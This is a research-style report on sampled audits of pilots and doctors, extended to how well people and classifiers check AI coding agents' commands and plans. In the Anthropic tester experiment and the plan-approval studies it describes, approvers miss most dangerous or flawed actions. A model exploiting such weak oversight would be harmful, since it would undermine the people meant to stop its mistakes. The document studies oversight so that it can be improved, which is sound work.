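IranAir published much fuller results. *Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012) reports that observers watched 132 flights in the first audit, in 2009, and 126 in the second. The airline allocated observations roughly in proportion to departures, with a minimum of ten per fleet, a fifth of what the FAA recommends. Three of its six fleets had only 10 or 11 observations in each audit, so a single flight could change a fleet's error rate by about ten percentage points.

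After the first audit, IranAir revised procedures in some fleets, as well as its policies on stable approaches and on conversation during critical phases of flight. It also sent memos to pilots and changed its training courses. In the second audit, every category of error that Darby lists was less common. Unstable approaches fell from 11.5 to 5 percent of flights (from about 15 flights to 6), a drop just short of statistical significance. Cross-checking errors fell from 59 to 20 percent of flights, which is far too much to explain by chance.

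Khoshkhoo, Jahangirian and Sharafbafi (2018), in *Analysis of Fleet Type Impact on the Threats and Errors*, added a third audit of 72 flights from 2015. They report the average number of errors per flight instead of the share of flights with an error, and by that measure the improvement looks much smaller.

| Type of error | Flights with at least one, 2009 | Flights with at least one, 2011 | Average per flight, 2009 | Average per flight, 2011 | Average per flight, 2015 |
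|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | 59 percent | 20 percent | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| Briefing | 36.5 percent | 12 percent | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Checklist | 17 percent | 9 percent | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Manual flying | 15 percent | 9 percent | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Standard callout | 11.5 percent | 7 percent | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Communication between the pilots | 46 percent | 30 percent | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.21 |

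The two sets of figures conflict. If 11.5 percent of flights in 2009 had at least one callout error, the average must have been at least 0.115 per flight, but the figure in the later paper is 0.06. For cross-checking, the share of flights with an error fell by two-thirds, while the average number of errors per flight fell by less than a fifth. Both could be true only if flights with cross-checking errors had an average of more than seven each in 2011, compared with about three in 2009. The airline may have recoded its data between the two publications, or one of the tables may contain mistakes.

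Across all types, errors fell from 5.71 per flight in 2009 to 4.3 in 2011 and 4.1 in 2015, so most of the improvement came between the first two audits. In January 2011, an IranAir Boeing 727 crashed near Urmia, killing 78 people. The airline began its second audit that year and presented the results in November, so it did not wait the full year the FAA advises after a major accident. IranAir's crews may have flown more carefully because of the new training, because of the crash, or because an observer was sitting behind them so soon after it.

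By 2015 the 727s had left the fleet and the MD-82 had joined it. Aircraft malfunctions had fallen from 0.67 per flight to 0.13, so crews had fewer problems to deal with. Khoshkhoo and colleagues credit better training for the decline in communication errors. This is plausible because most of the decline followed further changes to the training. They suggest callout errors rose because the airline had paid too little attention to them.

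### What before-and-after comparisons cannot exclude

Neither airline compared its crews with similar crews who had not been through the same changes. The effect of the changes therefore cannot be separated from the effects of everything else that happened between the audits, including new aircraft, new pilots and improvements across the industry.

The way airlines choose their targets also makes progress look greater than it is. Suppose an airline observes 50 flights and records 20 types of error, each with a true rate of 10 percent. By chance, the type recorded most often will appear on about 18 percent of flights. If the airline makes this type its priority, the recorded rate will probably be close to 10 percent in the next audit, even if the airline has done nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

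The observers can change too. Continental listed observer training among its targets in 2000, and better training can raise or lower the number of errors that observers record. IranAir briefed its observers on the audit's targets, which in the later audits included reducing threats and errors. An observer who knows that management hopes for fewer errors may not record doubtful cases as errors.

Publication bias is another problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 21 airlines had completed or begun a LOSA by October 2004, and only three had done more than one. An airline whose second audit looked worse than its first would have little reason to present the results at a conference. The people who reported the successes also had a stake in them, since they managed the programmes, worked for the airline or sold the audits.

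There appears to be no controlled trial of LOSA, thirty years after the first audit of threats and errors. A large airline could run one by auditing all its fleets, choosing at random which would make changes first, and comparing the fleets' flight data before the others made theirs. The number of fleets would limit the trial's precision, but several airlines could pool their results.

### Whether fewer errors mean safer flying

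A single airline cannot tell from its accident rate whether it has become safer. One with 1,000 flights a day and an average accident record would need about a century of data before a change and another century after it to have a good chance of confirming that its accident rate had halved. Airlines therefore count errors instead, but most errors have no consequences.

Merritt and Klinect report that crews mismanaged about 25 percent of their errors on 4,532 flights in the LOSA archive. Six percent of all errors led to another error, and 19 percent led directly to an undesired aircraft state. Procedural errors, such as omitted callouts, made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of the mismanaged ones. Errors in handling the aircraft made up a third of all errors and three-quarters of the mismanaged ones. A handling error was therefore more than four times as likely to be mismanaged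 as a procedural error.

An airline could greatly reduce its error total by eliminating hundreds of procedural errors, yet barely affect the errors that put aircraft in the wrong place. Checklist errors were only 5 percent of mismanaged errors, so Continental's reduction in checklist shortcuts probably had a small direct effect on safety. It may have mattered more in rare emergencies, when a crew could need an item it had skipped.

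Unstable approaches are a better proxy for accidents, although most of them also end well. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports archive figures that Klinect presented at a safety conference. About 4 percent of flights had an unstable approach. Of those, 87 percent landed uneventfully, 3 percent abandoned the approach and 10 percent landed long, short or well off the centreline. A 70 percent fall in unstable approaches would prevent many of these poor landings if the approaches an airline eliminates are as risky as those that remain.

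### Deliberate deviations and other errors

Klinect's presentation gave another reason to care about minor departures from procedure, because it showed that crews who deviated deliberately also made more unintentional errors. By then the archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines, and observers had recorded at least one deliberate deviation on 49 percent of flights.

| Deliberate deviations on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
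|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

All three groups faced about the same number of threats, so harder flights do not obviously explain the difference. Klinect argues that small deviations add up to a culture of noncompliance. A crew that habitually skips callouts and cross-checks would also lose its means of catching other mistakes.

The figures show only a correlation, though, and the observers may have produced part of it. An observer who writes down every small lapse will record more errors of both kinds than a lenient colleague. Observers also have to guess at intent, and they code repeated omissions as deliberate when the pilots may have been tired, which would cause other errors too.

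At Continental, deliberate checklist shortcuts fell but unintentional checklist errors did not. If the shortcuts caused the errors, a large fall in shortcuts should have reduced the errors too. This is only one airline and one kind of error, but it suggests that careless crews produce both, and that stopping the shortcuts does not by itself make a crew more attentive.

Some deviations are also attempts to fly safely. In one of Klinect's examples, air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to maintain 160 knots on the approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, as another rule required, and never told the controller. His decision could have endangered the aircraft behind him, but an airline that responded only by telling its captains to obey speed instructions might get more unstable approaches. Merritt and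 Klinect acknowledge that a high rate of deliberate deviation can be a sign that an airline has too many procedures.

### Dekker's case against counting errors

Dekker, a professor of human factors at Lund University, takes this doubt much further in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, which opens with a deliberately absurd calculation. Medical errors kill up to 98,000 Americans a year, and there are about 700,000 physicians. Gun accidents kill about 1,500, and there are 80 million gun owners. By this count, a physician is about 7,500 times as likely as a gun owner to kill someone by mistake. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is useless as a guide to safety because the two groups do completely different things.

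Dekker's first serious objection is that what counts as an error depends on the observer. A LOSA observer who sees a pilot enter the wrong altitude may code it as a procedural error or as a lack of proficiency, and both codes can be legitimate. Dekker also cites a study by Hollnagel and Amalberti in which psychologists and air traffic controllers watched controllers at work and counted errors with the same method. Despite their shared training, only a few errors appeared on both groups' lists. The controllers under observation explained that some of the "errors" were deliberate strategies for dealing with problems the observers had not noticed.

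He thinks more training for observers would not solve this, because it would only teach them to share the same assumptions. The physicians who discussed charts in pairs came to agree mainly with their own partners, which provides some support for his view.

He then argues that counting errors makes sense only if fewer errors mean more safety, an assumption he calls a "folk model" that lacks supporting evidence. Procedures are always incomplete, so people create safety partly by adapting to situations the procedures did not anticipate. He would rather examine whether an organisation dismisses accidents elsewhere as irrelevant, whether managers defer to people with expertise, and whether past success has made everyone complacent.

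The argument is strongest against codes that depend on what a pilot meant or knew, and much weaker against undesired aircraft states. An aircraft 300 feet below its assigned altitude is in the wrong place whatever the crew intended, and the flight recorder will confirm it. LOSA observers also write a full account of each flight, so the audit produces more than counts.

Dekker concedes that his alternatives are also open to interpretation. Two researchers could easily disagree about whether an airline is complacent, and an airline could not use that judgment to tell whether a new checklist had helped. His critique is a good reason to distrust a falling error count, but a weaker reason to ignore a fall in unstable approaches that the flight data confirm.

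### Audit and feedback in medicine

Medicine has controlled trials of auditing, which aviation lacks. In audit and feedback, someone measures how often clinicians follow a recommended practice and reports the results to them, often alongside a target or their colleagues' results. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, updated its review of this method in March 2025. *Audit and feedback: effects on professional practice*, by Ivers and colleagues, covers 292 studies, up from 140 in the 2012 version. Most of the studies concerned physicians, and the most common topics were prescribing and ordering tests.

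For yes-or-no measures of practice, 177 studies compared feedback with no feedback. The median improvement was small, at 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 8.6 points. When the reviewers combined the studies, giving more weight to larger ones, the average gain was 6.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If 60 in 100 patients would have received the recommended treatment without feedback, about 66 would receive it with feedback.

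Feedback helped most where performance had been poor to begin with. It also tended to work better when it:

- covered the individual clinician instead of a whole team;
- compared her with the best performers or a benchmark;
- involved a local colleague she knew;
- let her discuss the results instead of only reading them;
- came with help and a plan of action.

Comparison with the average of all colleagues showed no clear benefit. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers because the 2012 version had linked it to larger ones. Most of these findings come from comparisons between trials that also differed in other ways, so they are less certain than the average effect. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback do support showing clinicians how their peers perform.

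LOSA has several of these features, including benchmarks, trusted colleagues and a plan of action. It is also anonymous, which may help the airline see normal behaviour but rules out individual feedback, one of the more effective ways to change that behaviour.

### Random visits to doctors in Ontario and Quebec

Medical regulators in two Canadian provinces have selected individual doctors at random for checks. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario began developing its peer assessment programme in the late 1970s. It picked doctors at random and later added those who reached the age of 70. A doctor in the same field visited the practice, read a sample of patients' records and discussed them with the doctor being assessed.

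McAuley and colleagues (1990), in *Five-year results of the peer assessment program*, reported on more than 900 assessments from the first half of the 1980s. The assessors found serious deficiencies in care or records at roughly one in seven general practices but very few specialist practices. Older doctors, those who worked alone and those who did not belong to the family physicians' professional college were more likely to do badly. When the regulator reassessed the doctors found deficient 6 to 12 months later, more than half had made the main improvements it had asked for.

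Regression to the mean could account for some of the improvement, because the regulator reassessed the doctors who had scored worst. Suppose the correlation between two assessments of the same doctor is 0.46, the reliability that Hofer and colleagues found for one review of diabetes care. A doctor who first scored two standard deviations below average would be expected to score only about 0.9 below the second time, without changing anything. This is less of a concern for improvements that an assessor can verify directly, such as a medicine list in every chart, though better records don't necessarily mean better care.

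Quebec's regulator, the Collège des médecins, also inspects practices, selecting some doctors at random and others because of risk factors such as age. Its inspectors read records and may interview the doctor about particular cases. *Family physicians in Montreal meet the mark!* (Goulet and colleagues, 2002) examined a random sample of the city's family doctors and concluded that their performance was generally good. *Influence of remedial professional development programs for poorly performing physicians* (Goulet, Gagnon and Gingras, 2007) reported that doctors performed better after they completed retraining designed for their particular weaknesses.

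Unlike a LOSA, these programmes can find a doctor whom nobody has complained about and require her to improve. They are also expensive for what they find. If one general practice in seven has a serious deficiency, assessors visit seven practices on average to find one, and they would visit many more among specialists.

### Ten hospitals in North Carolina

A hospital can improve its compliance with recommended practices without reducing harm to patients. *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) tested whether harm had fallen in ten randomly selected hospitals in North Carolina, a state chosen because its hospitals had been unusually active in patient safety. Reviewers applied the Global Trigger Tool to 2,341 randomly chosen admissions from 2002 to 2007.

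The hospitals' own reviewers found 588 harms, or about 25 per 100 admissions, and judged almost two-thirds of them preventable. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate of harm fell by about 1 percent a year, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a 6 percent annual fall to a 4 percent annual rise. Over five years, that could mean anything from a 27 percent fall to a 22 percent rise, so the study rules out a dramatic improvement, but a worthwhile one is still possible.

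A second team of reviewers from outside the hospitals found a larger decline in preventable harm, about 8 percent a year, which narrowly missed statistical significance. If that decline was real, preventable harm fell by about a third over five years. A reader's conclusion depends on which reviewers they trust and how well those reviewers could tell preventable harm from other harm.

The study tested whether years of general safety work had produced a visible fall in harm. The researchers reviewed the records afterwards, so the hospitals did not have these results to act on during the period. The study therefore did not test whether measuring harm reduces it, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that it does not.

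Later figures are more encouraging. *Trends in Adverse Event Rates in Hospitalized Patients* (Eldridge et al., 2022) used the records of about 245,000 patients in more than 3,000 US hospitals. Between 2010 and 2019, adverse events fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 discharges among heart attack patients, and by similar proportions among patients with pneumonia or major surgery. Many changes were under way at once, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from auditing.

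### Being sampled and acting on the sample

The reported gains in aviation are much larger than those in medicine. The airline ICAO describes cut unstable approaches by 21 percentage points, more than three times the average gain in the Cochrane review. Some of the difference may be real, because an airline can rewrite a procedure for every pilot at once, whereas each clinician who receives feedback decides whether to act on it. But the airlines' figures also include any improvement from other causes, and they come from the few airlines that chose to publish. The medical trials exclude most of those other causes by comparing similar clinicians over the same period. The medical evidence is therefore much stronger, although it mostly concerns prescriptions and tests rather than harm to patients.

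The trials also help separate the effect of feedback from the effect of being measured, which the airlines' audits combine. Researchers have to measure clinicians' practice in both groups, usually from records, but they give feedback to only one. The difference between the groups therefore comes from the feedback and whatever accompanied it, often education, not from the measurement. If knowing that someone was checking had improved both groups equally, the trials would not have detected it.

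The evidence on how being checked affects behavior comes from the hand-hygiene studies and the Indonesian villages. In the hand-hygiene studies, the effect vanished soon after the observer left. In the villages, audits were certain and carried penalties. Pilots face neither a certain audit nor penalties under LOSA, so it is unlikely to change how they fly when no observer is aboard. If Continental's improvement was real and lasting, it probably came from the new procedures and training.

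Ontario's programme could improve care even among doctors it never assesses, because any doctor who knows that an assessor might visit has a reason to keep better records and perhaps to practise more carefully. Reassessing the doctors who did badly would not measure this effect, which might be larger than the effect on those doctors. The regulator could measure it by randomly giving some doctors a higher chance of a visit, as Zamboni and Litschig did with Brazilian municipalities, and comparing the quality of care in the two groups.

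## How well people check AI-generated plans

Researchers have studied the mistakes of pilots and doctors for decades, but they began only recently to measure how well people check what AI systems propose. The early results are poor. In one experiment, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and in another, they distrusted about one flawed plan in eight.

### What an approver sees

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, can ask the user to approve single actions or a whole plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user reads the command and can allow it, refuse it or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. The command runs as soon as the user allows it.

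The agent can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. A plan shows the purpose of the work, which a single command often doesn't, but it leaves out details that can matter a great deal. For example, "Delete the old log files" is a sensible step, but the command that carries it out may name the wrong folder.

Many users have set Claude Code to ask for their approval less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Nearly all of these rules let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

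In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews each action in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

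### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high approval rate to "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve.

They may be right, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. One approver reads every command closely, while another refuses 30 at random.

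| | Careful approver | Careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused, out of 10 | 9 | Probably none |
| Safe commands refused, out of 990 | 21 | About 30 |
| Approval rate | 97 percent | 97 percent |

If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9 percent and look even more careless than these two. The approval rate is informative only when somebody knows which commands the approver should have refused.

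Users reject plans much more often, 39 percent of the time. This suggests that people do read plans, perhaps because plans arrive less often and rejecting one before work begins wastes little effort. But the high rejection rate does not prove that approvers catch the flawed plans, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because she wanted a different design or because reading it reminded her of something she had forgotten to ask for.

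### One dangerous command among routine ones

To find out what approvers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

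Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The company also ran its classifier on the same commands and published enough counts to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, so they apparently tended to miss the same commands it did.

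Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent of those that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared.

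Anthropic used these results to promote the classifier as a replacement for human approval, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would not have hurt them, and a programmer guarding her own company's database might be more alert. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. Even so, the catch rate of 13.6 percent would have to be much higher for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

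Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those under the classifier. These figures can't be used to estimate the rate for all sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

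### An agent's plan before it runs

The experiment closest to an approver's job is in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). Its analysis covers 248 people recruited online, who saw step-by-step plans that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written for six everyday tasks. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. An agent then carried out each plan in a simulation.

About half of the participants could edit the plans by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the other 127 could not. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The table covers the 127 who could not edit, split by whether they could step in while the agent was working.

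| Task | Plan | Share who distrusted it, by group |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11 and 20 percent |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 21 and 11 percent |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 10 and 3 percent |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 6 and 3 percent |
| Book return flights | Correct | 13 and 16 percent |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 19 and 19 percent |

On average, participants distrusted about 13 percent of the flawed plans and about 13 percent of the correct ones. Their distrust seems to have been unrelated to whether a plan was flawed, although the flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. Participants distrusted the long, correct plan for Japan more than the flawed plan for the television.

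Some of this trust was reasonable, because the agent often recovered from a flawed plan. It paid the credit card bill correctly about three-quarters of the time. The currency task is a fairer test, because the unedited plan failed every time. The user had asked the agent to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. At least 80 percent of each group trusted the plan, although a tutorial had explained this rule.

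Letting people edit the plans helped on the currency task, where 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit got the right result, compared with nobody in the other groups. But participants also changed plans that were already correct. The alarm plan needed no changes, and the success rates on that task were 95 and 89 percent in the groups that could not edit, compared with 75 and 82 percent in the groups that could. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and it did not improve people's judgment of which plans to trust.

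Participants who said they knew more about language models trusted the assistant more, but were no better at telling good plans from bad. The participants were members of the public rating their own expertise, so the result may not hold for a professional who approves plans in her own field. GPT-3.5 is also far behind the models of 2026. Newer models would probably not make the currency mistake, but their mistakes could be harder to see.

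### Doctors given wrong advice

Specialists do better than the public, at least when they form their own answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical literature. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors because CORA's answers already contained enough.

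Accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. In 48 of the 736 decisions, a physician who had been right received wrong advice. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of those 48 decisions, or 65 percent. The result depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77 percent) | 17 of 50 (34 percent) |
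| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (35 percent) | 23 of 25 (92 percent) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but about two-thirds gave in when they thought a source backed it up. The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random. A physician who already half believed the answer may have read the source more generously, so finding the citation convincing could be partly a sign of being persuaded and not the cause. Either way, looking at the evidence, as a careful approver should, did not protect these physicians from accepting the wrong answer.

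*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the advice did not remove the effect.

The counts that Chanda and colleagues report also imply that the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer CORA gave. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, and the physicians were right less often with its help. They reached the right answer in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, but rejected its correct advice in 61 decisions where they had been wrong themselves. Two randomised trials that *AI Consilium* cites, one from 2026, also found that physicians working with a model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

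A hospital usually adds a physician's approval to catch the model's mistakes. A physician who accepts every answer catches none of them, however high her average accuracy, so these results don't justify approving everything. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians ended up with the right answer in about a third, which is a better measure of the safeguard than the 82.6 percent figure.

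Even a third may be too high for approvers in general, because the physicians committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, whereas an approver usually reads the plan before thinking about what it should contain.

### Sixty thousand denials in a month

Outside experiments, the best-documented case of mass sign-off involves doctors at the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover that test or treatment. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, to reject.

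According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 at a time in about ten seconds, without opening a patient's file. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. That many claims would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but nearly five years of full-time work at five minutes each, the typical time for a chart in the study by Marks and colleagues.

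One affected patient, Nick van Terheyden, was himself a physician. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and one company document predicted that only 5 percent would appeal. Cigna could therefore learn very little from a low appeal rate about whether its doctors' denials were correct.

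In an undated statement, Cigna called the story a gross mischaracterisation. It said PxDx only matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. According to Cigna, PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and 94 percent of the claims it checks are paid automatically. The company also said PxDx runs only after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and a doctor's office can correct the code and resubmit the claim. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that, according to Cigna, a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually, with no more than 50 sent at a time.

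The limit of 50 matches the former doctor's description and is consistent with the 1.2-second figure. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less here than whether the doctors exercised any judgment. Cigna sent medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases each had cleared, but those counts don't measure judgment.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case, including every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that three plaintiffs failed because Cigna produced evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through PxDx. But the judge let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in members' interests, go ahead. The health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary.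 Cigna argued that its process met this requirement, but the judge rejected a reading under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

He was ruling on whether the lawsuit could continue, and has not found that the doctors failed to review claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies the allegations. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on 24 August, shows that Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs proposed to ask the court by 29 October to let them represent a wider class of patients, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

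### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

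These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them shortly before then. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review), and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Data Protection Report, 2026). Even then, the high-risk rules will mostly not cover programmers who approve a coding agent's commands.

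Under British data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision about someone counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. If such a decision is significant, the person has the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. Employers and lenders therefore have a reason to show that their reviewers are meaningfully involved.

Under guidance on AI that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote before the act, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its output. The office also advises organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. The reasons are essential because an honest reviewer of a very good system will also agree with it nearly every time.

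Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could train its approvers, warn them about over-reliance and give them a stop button, and still not know whether they would notice a dangerous plan.

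## Designing a sampled audit of plan approvers

No published study appears to have applied LOSA to people who approve plans written by AI systems. Chart review has come closer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where clinicians could ask a tool built on GPT-4o to comment on their notes. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 patient records and found that the tool had made harmful recommendations in 115 of them. The clinicians appeared to have followed this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so they kept it out of the final notes in only 48 (42 percent). Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The records alone could not show whether a clinician had weighed the bad advice or simply accepted it.

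*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where people agreed with an AI system, to find rubber-stamping. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) calls for audits of clinical AI to cover how well clinicians and the system reason together. The design below is an inference from the airline and hospital precedents, and nobody seems to have tried it as a whole.

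A sampled audit depends on good records, which many organisations lack. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 software developers about their work with AI coding agents. While 63 percent required approval or warnings before risky actions, only 20 percent logged or audited what the agents did. Before an audit, the rest would have to start saving each plan exactly as the approver saw it, along with the approver's decision.

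### Sixty approvers and 12,000 plans

Suppose an organisation has 60 approvers who handle 12,000 plans a month, or 200 each. They approve 11,400 and refuse 600. About 500 of the approved plans are high-risk because they move money, delete data or change a system that customers depend on.

The auditors draw 300 approvals at random from one month's work, then another 100 at random from the high-risk plans. They also place 60 seeded cases, which are test plans with a known flaw, among the approvers' ordinary work. Each audited approval takes about four hours of staff time.

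| Step | Staff time |
|---|---|
| A second expert reviews the plan | 90 minutes |
| An interviewer talks to the approver for half an hour | 60 minutes between them |
| Two reviewers score the answers | 30 minutes each |
| A panel of three checks the coding | 10 minutes each |

The 400 real cases therefore take 1,600 hours, about a month's work for ten people. Sixty approvers work roughly 9,600 hours a month, so auditing every month would add a sixth to the hours spent on approval. Auditing one month a year would add about 1.4 percent.

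Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* warns insurers against relying on samples. If AI raises an insurer's output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, the review team does not grow fivefold, so it reads 10 percent of the decisions and later perhaps 5 percent. This is a good objection to using samples to catch individual bad decisions, but a weak one to using them to estimate a rate, because a random sample of 300 approvals estimates a rate about as precisely for 60,000 plans as for 12,000.

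### One audited approval

In a hypothetical case, an AI system writes a plan to retire a company's old customer database. The plan is to copy the records to a new database, switch the billing software over, wait a day and delete the old database. The approver approves the plan. But another program, which prints invoices on the first of each month, still reads the old database, and a one-day wait in the middle of the month will not reveal this.

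The audit coordinator sends the plan to a second expert on another team, along with everything the approver could see at the time. To guard against outcome bias, the coordinator withholds the approver's decision and what happened afterwards. The coordinator also mixes in 40 refused plans, which need no interview and add 60 hours, and a few seeded ones, because an expert who received only approved plans could guess the decision. The expert writes down her own decision and reasons before discussing the plan. In this example, she would send the plan back because it includes no step to check what else uses the old database.

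Within two working days, an interviewer asks the approver to explain from memory what the plan does, what could go wrong and what would have made her refuse it. The interviewer then shows her the plan and repeats the questions, as in chart-stimulated recall, and records the two sets of answers separately. The second set is fairer to an approver who handles ten plans a day and may forget one she read closely.

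This approver remembers the copying, the switch and the deletion. She says the copying might fail halfway and that she would have refused a plan that deleted the old records before checking the new ones. She does not mention other programs, even with the plan in front of her. Two reviewers who have read the plan score her answers without knowing her name or the second expert's verdict.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Her score |
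|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the plan do? | Cannot say | Knows the aim but not the steps | Describes every step that changes something | 2 |
| What could go wrong? | Names no particular risk | Names a real risk but misses a more serious one | Names the most serious risks | 1 |
| What would have led to refusal? | Nothing in particular | A condition too vague to check | A condition she could have checked in this plan | 2 |

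The reviewers will often disagree. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports a pilot for an audit of clinical AI in which ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions. Kappa was 0.28 for whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 for whether it could do moderate or severe harm, and 0.04, hardly better than chance, for whether it was unacceptable. The researchers had already picked out all 50 as errors, which probably lowered kappa.

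*Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* (2026) is a trial protocol for a system that answers heart patients' questions. Two experts score a random 20 percent of the answers each week and aim for agreement with a kappa of at least 0.80. Auditors of approvals should not count on that much agreement, though narrow questions would help. Reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a plan deletes something it cannot restore than on whether the plan is acceptable.

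When the two scores differ, a third reviewer scores the case. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that pooling the judgments of only two people almost never improves accuracy.

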